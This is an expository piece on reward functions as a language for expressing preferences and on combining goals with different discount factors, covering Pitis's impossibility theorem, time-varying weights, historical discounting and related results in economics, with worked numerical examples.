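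Abel and Ho suggest thinking of rewards as a language and preferences as the meaning of its sentences. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two reward functions with very different numbers can express the same preferences. Asking whether reward is enough is like asking whether a language can express everything we want to say. Abel and Ho list eleven such languages, including step rewards, average reward, strict priority and temporal logic, and compare what each can express with how easy it is to use in calculations.

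Step rewards do well on the second test because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a planner can work it out once and use it in every plan that passes through that state. Several other languages can express more, but some make planning harder. Abel and Ho don't say which language is best, and they leave open which axioms goals should satisfy and whether to start from rewards or from preferences. Starting from rewards makes it easy to calculate what the agent should do, but we still have to find out which preferences we have expressed. If we start from preferences, we know what we want, but there may be no compact way to write it down or practical way to plan for it.

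## Combining goals that discount the future at different rates

If two goals are both discounted sums of rewards with the same discount factor, an agent can add their rewards at each step and get another discounted sum. If the discount factors differ, an agent that adds the goals together may keep abandoning its own plans.

### Work and play

Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The person cares much less about future play than about play today, so play has a discount factor of 0.5. The benefits of work arrive later anyway, so work tomorrow is nearly as good as work today, and its discount factor is 0.9. To value a plan, the person adds its discounted total for play to its discounted total for work:

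| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the person has the same four plans, with the same values, so they play again and put off work for another day. They end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

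Today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person plans to work. When tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so they play. Each goal discounts the future consistently, but the relative weight of work and play depends on how far away the day is.

Foreseeing the problem doesn't solve it, and the person still needs some way to commit themselves. Even if they know that they will play every day from tomorrow on, playing today still adds 0.5 and working adds only 0.3, so they have no reason to work today unless it would make them more likely to work later.

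### Averaged discount curves

The same thing happens when both goals value the same reward. Suppose a reward counts equally towards two goals with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent gives the goals equal weight. The agent then multiplies a future reward by the average of the two discounts:

| Days until the reward | First goal | Second goal | Average | Average divided by the previous day's |
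|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

The combination has no constant discount factor. The last column keeps rising towards 0.9 because the first goal soon contributes almost nothing. So the agent is more patient about the distant future than about the next few days. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that if an agent applies the same discount curve afresh every day, only a constant discount factor guarantees that it won't change its mind.

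The economists Stephen Marglin (1963) and Martin Feldstein (1964) found it hard to derive a single constant discount rate for a society whose members discount differently. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) illustrates this with a couple who add their utilities. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8. A reward of 10 today is worth 20 to them together, and a reward of 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If we delay both rewards by a day, the 10 is worth 13 and the 15 is worth 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

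If a group's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average discount after t days is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists and economists often use this curve, known as hyperbolic discounting, to describe human impatience. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person who seems inconsistent over time may be combining several motives that are each consistent.

The group's discount rate can also fall over time when its members divide up their income instead of sharing every reward. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study groups that divide their income efficiently at each moment, so that impatient members get more early and patient members get more later. The group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates that gives more weight to members who are less bothered by fluctuations in consumption. People are usually less bothered by a fluctuation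 of a given size as they get richer. The patient members' rates therefore count for more as their consumption grows, and the group's discount rate falls.

Combining the goals by a method other than addition doesn't help. Jackson and Yariv proved that if a group's utility function respects unanimous preferences and satisfies Koopmans's conditions, including stationarity, it must follow the preferences of a single member, or of several members with the same discount factor. Stéphane Zuber similarly concluded in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) that if a group's preferences respect unanimity, stay consistent over time and don't depend on the past, they can be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

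These results depend on which options the group compares. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), if a group only compares single rewards that arrive on known dates, it can use any discount rate between its members' lowest and highest without overruling a unanimous preference. If the dates are uncertain and the group must maximise expected discounted utility, it has to adopt one member's discount rate. The group can avoid this by allowing a wider class of preferences, but it then has to give up expected discounted utility.

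### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves a version of the result for an agent that moves between states and combines several goals. It has four conditions:

- Expected utility: the preferences for each goal, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two futures the same way before and after the step that leads to them. This also applies to each goal separately.
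- Pareto indifference: the same condition as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Technical conditions: the method has to work for any goals that satisfy the first two conditions, and every goal must be able to affect the result.

No method of combining goals satisfies all four, provided that the agent has at least three policies and none of them is a mixture of the other two. We can see why from the example of work and play. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined utility is a weighted sum with fixed weights. By dynamic consistency, it is also a reward for the next step plus γ times the utility of what follows, where γ is the combined discount factor. Suppose both weights are 1, and consider three futures that could start tomorrow:

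| Future | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Play for one day, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| A 90 percent chance of always working, otherwise always playing | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| An even chance of always working or always playing | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first two futures are equally good for work but differ by 0.4 for play, so tomorrow their combined utilities will differ by 0.4. Seen from today, this difference is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so γ must be 0.5. The first and third futures are equally good for play but differ by 1.2 for work. Seen from today, this difference is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so γ must be 0.9, which contradicts the first comparison.

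Other weights don't help. If the goals have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the same two comparisons give

w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

The weights, whether positive or negative, cancel unless one of them is zero, which would mean ignoring that goal. So both goals must have the same discount factor as the combination.

### Letting the weights change

The proof assumes that the agent will use the same weights tomorrow as today. Pitis drops this assumption and multiplies each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step. For work and play, this gives:

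| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | Value of playing that day | Value of working that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

The person now plays on the first day and works every day after that. They have no reason to change the plan on the second day, because they give playing and working that day the same values as they did when looking ahead from the first day.

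This makes the rewards history-dependent. A day of play is worth 0.5 on the first day but 0.25 on the second. To calculate the rewards, the agent only has to remember how much each goal's weight has changed so far, which takes one extra number per goal. In the example, counting the days is enough. If a goal's discount factor depended on the agent's actions, these numbers would depend on what the agent had done.

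Economists had already found the same rule for groups. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the earlier impossibility results confused three properties:

- Time consistency: the plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- Time invariance: tomorrow, the group will rank futures that start then as it now ranks the same futures starting today.
- Stationarity: Koopmans's condition, that delaying two futures behind the same event doesn't change today's ranking of them.

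Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. If people have different discount factors and more than one of them counts, the group's preferences can't be stationary, so they can't be both time consistent and time invariant. Fixed weights make them time invariant, and weights that change by the rule above make them time consistent. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá 2016) derives the same rule from how a group whose members have different discount factors would efficiently save and divide what it produces.

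The distinction also changes how to read an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which people chose payments for a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the people choosing were more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones, and fewer than 2 percent were classed as time consistent. Millner and Heal object that everyone chose between fixed sequences once and for all. For example, a participant might choose between 105 now and 160 a period later, then between the same amounts, both delayed by a period. These choices test stationarity, but they don't show whether anyone would abandon a plan halfway through.

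A 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues provides better evidence. The data strongly contradicted a model with fixed weights and one discount factor, but gave considerable support to a model in which each person's weight changes by the rule above. Adams and colleagues had taken this as a sign of inconsistency, whereas Millner and Heal interpret many of these households as following a consistent plan.

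*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) cites Pitis's theorem and studies how to calculate the best plan. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises each one's earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

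| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand now and Bob never wants to expand, but their total utility is highest if they expand in two years. To follow this plan, they have to keep track of how many years have passed. If they reset their weights to be equal each year, they would always decide to wait two more years and would never expand.

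Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent serving several people can always maximise their total while remembering only how many steps have passed. After enough steps, it does whatever is best for the most patient person and considers the others only to break ties. Such a plan is fairly quick to calculate, as long as no two discount factors are extremely close. An agent that isn't allowed to count steps may do worse, and even deciding whether it can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

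### Should the first day decide?

The changing weights keep the agent consistent by making it follow the first day's preferences forever. Millner and Heal prove that the rule is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and measuring each person's total utility from the starting date. By the eleventh day, work has about 357 times the weight of play, and the person would take a day off only if play were more than 200 times as enjoyable as usual. Yet someone who first considered work and play on that day would weight them equally.

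Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period and considers it a strong reason not to rely on dynamic consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change. We could instead treat each day as a separate decision-maker and add up their preferences, giving each a positive weight. But with infinitely many days and bounded utilities, some finite number of early days would decide the rest of the future, which Pitis doesn't consider much better.

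We could treat all days equally by choosing the fixed policy that is best for an average day. In the work-and-play example, that policy is to always work, which is worth 3.00 as judged from any day. Playing on the first day and working from then on would raise the value judged from the first day to 3.20 without lowering the value judged from any later day, so treating all days equally means passing up a Pareto improvement.

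Another approach is to accept that later decision-makers will make their own choices. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) does this for a firm whose shareholders have different discount rates. It looks for an equilibrium policy, one that the decision-maker at each date is willing to follow given what later ones will do. This approach doesn't help with work and play, where playing every day is an equilibrium because playing today adds more than working, whatever the person expects to do later.

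Whether the original weights should bind the agent may depend on whose preferences they represent. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. If the planner then divided the remaining money by giving the twins equal weight again, she would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. In this case it seems right to keep to the original plan.

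Their other example is a country with enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract by weighing the views of the people then alive. Millner and Heal expect each generation to start with fresh weights, because earlier generations no longer have a say. They present this as a prediction and don't claim it would be right.

Someone choosing between work and play is a bit like the twins, in that they have already spent time on play. But the twins can start counting from the date of the inheritance, and most people have no such natural date for work and play. If the person started counting on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, the rule would make Tuesday the only day they ever played, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary date should matter so much.

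### Forgetting old weights gradually

Pitis proposes two compromises, which rely on the distant future having very little weight on the first day. By the first day's weights, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth at least 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, which is more than the 3.00 from always working. So one compromise is to reset the weights after a fixed number of days. With a reset every 30 days, the person would play one day in every 30.

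The other compromise, historical discounting, replaces the old weights gradually. Each day, the agent updates the weights by the rule above, then multiplies them by a number η between 0 and 1 and adds 1 − η times the weights it would choose if it started afresh that day. If η is 1, the weights chosen on the first day determine all later weights, and if η is 0, the agent ignores the past.

Suppose η is 0.95 and the combined discount factor is 0.9. On the second day, the weight of play is 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05, or about 0.58, and the weight of work is still 1. Playing is worth 0.29 and working 0.3, so the person works. The weight of play keeps falling but levels off at about 0.11, so the person will still take a day off for something about six times as enjoyable as ordinary play.

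Pitis tests this on a person whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, they gradually stop caring about the original kind of play and start to value occasional play. This new goal has a discount factor of 0.9, and a day of play is worth 0.5 only if the person hasn't played in the previous nine days. The weight of work in each day's fresh preferences stays at 1. The last column gives the value of the resulting plan by the first day's preferences:

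| η | What the person does | Value to the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
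| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

When η is 0.95, the plan is only about 1 percent worse by the first day's preferences than the best plan by those preferences alone, and the person still ends up playing every ten days, as they later want to. When η is 0, the loss is about 18 percent. But a high η delays acting on the later preferences. At 0.98, the person works for 50 days before playing again, although their preferences finish changing by the tenth day. The theorem doesn't determine how long a delay is reasonable, so somebody has to decide that.

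### The combined discount factor

The theorem also doesn't determine the combined discount factor. The rule for changing the weights fixes only their ratio, so we can multiply all the weights by the same number and adjust the combined factor to match. Pitis mentions several ways to choose this factor, such as using the highest factor of any goal. Another is to make the weights add up to one at every step. Alcalá shows that the combined factor is then the weighted average of the goals' discount factors, using the current weights. For work and play, this gives 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81 for the first three steps, the same as in the averaged discount curve.

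If the agent follows the original rule, the choice of combined factor doesn't affect its actions, because multiplying every weight by the same number never changes which action is best. The choice does matter for historical discounting, which adds fresh weights to old ones. If η is 0.95 and the combined factor is fixed at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the weight of work grows by more than 20 percent a day, and the fresh weights soon become negligible beside it. The agent then never forgets its old weights, although the method was meant to make it forget them. Pitis regards the choice as a question of values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

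We could avoid the problem by giving every goal the same discount factor. Pitis compares this to using one set of probabilities for everyone's goals, and leaves open whether there is a correct time preference that could override the ones people have. A shared discount factor would make the person in the example consistent, but it wouldn't get them to work. Always playing would be worth 5.00 and always working 3.00 if both discount factors were 0.9, or 1.00 and 0.60 if both were 0.5. Work was attractive only because its value was discounted more slowly, so anyone who overrides the discount factors also has to reconsider how much weight each goal should get.
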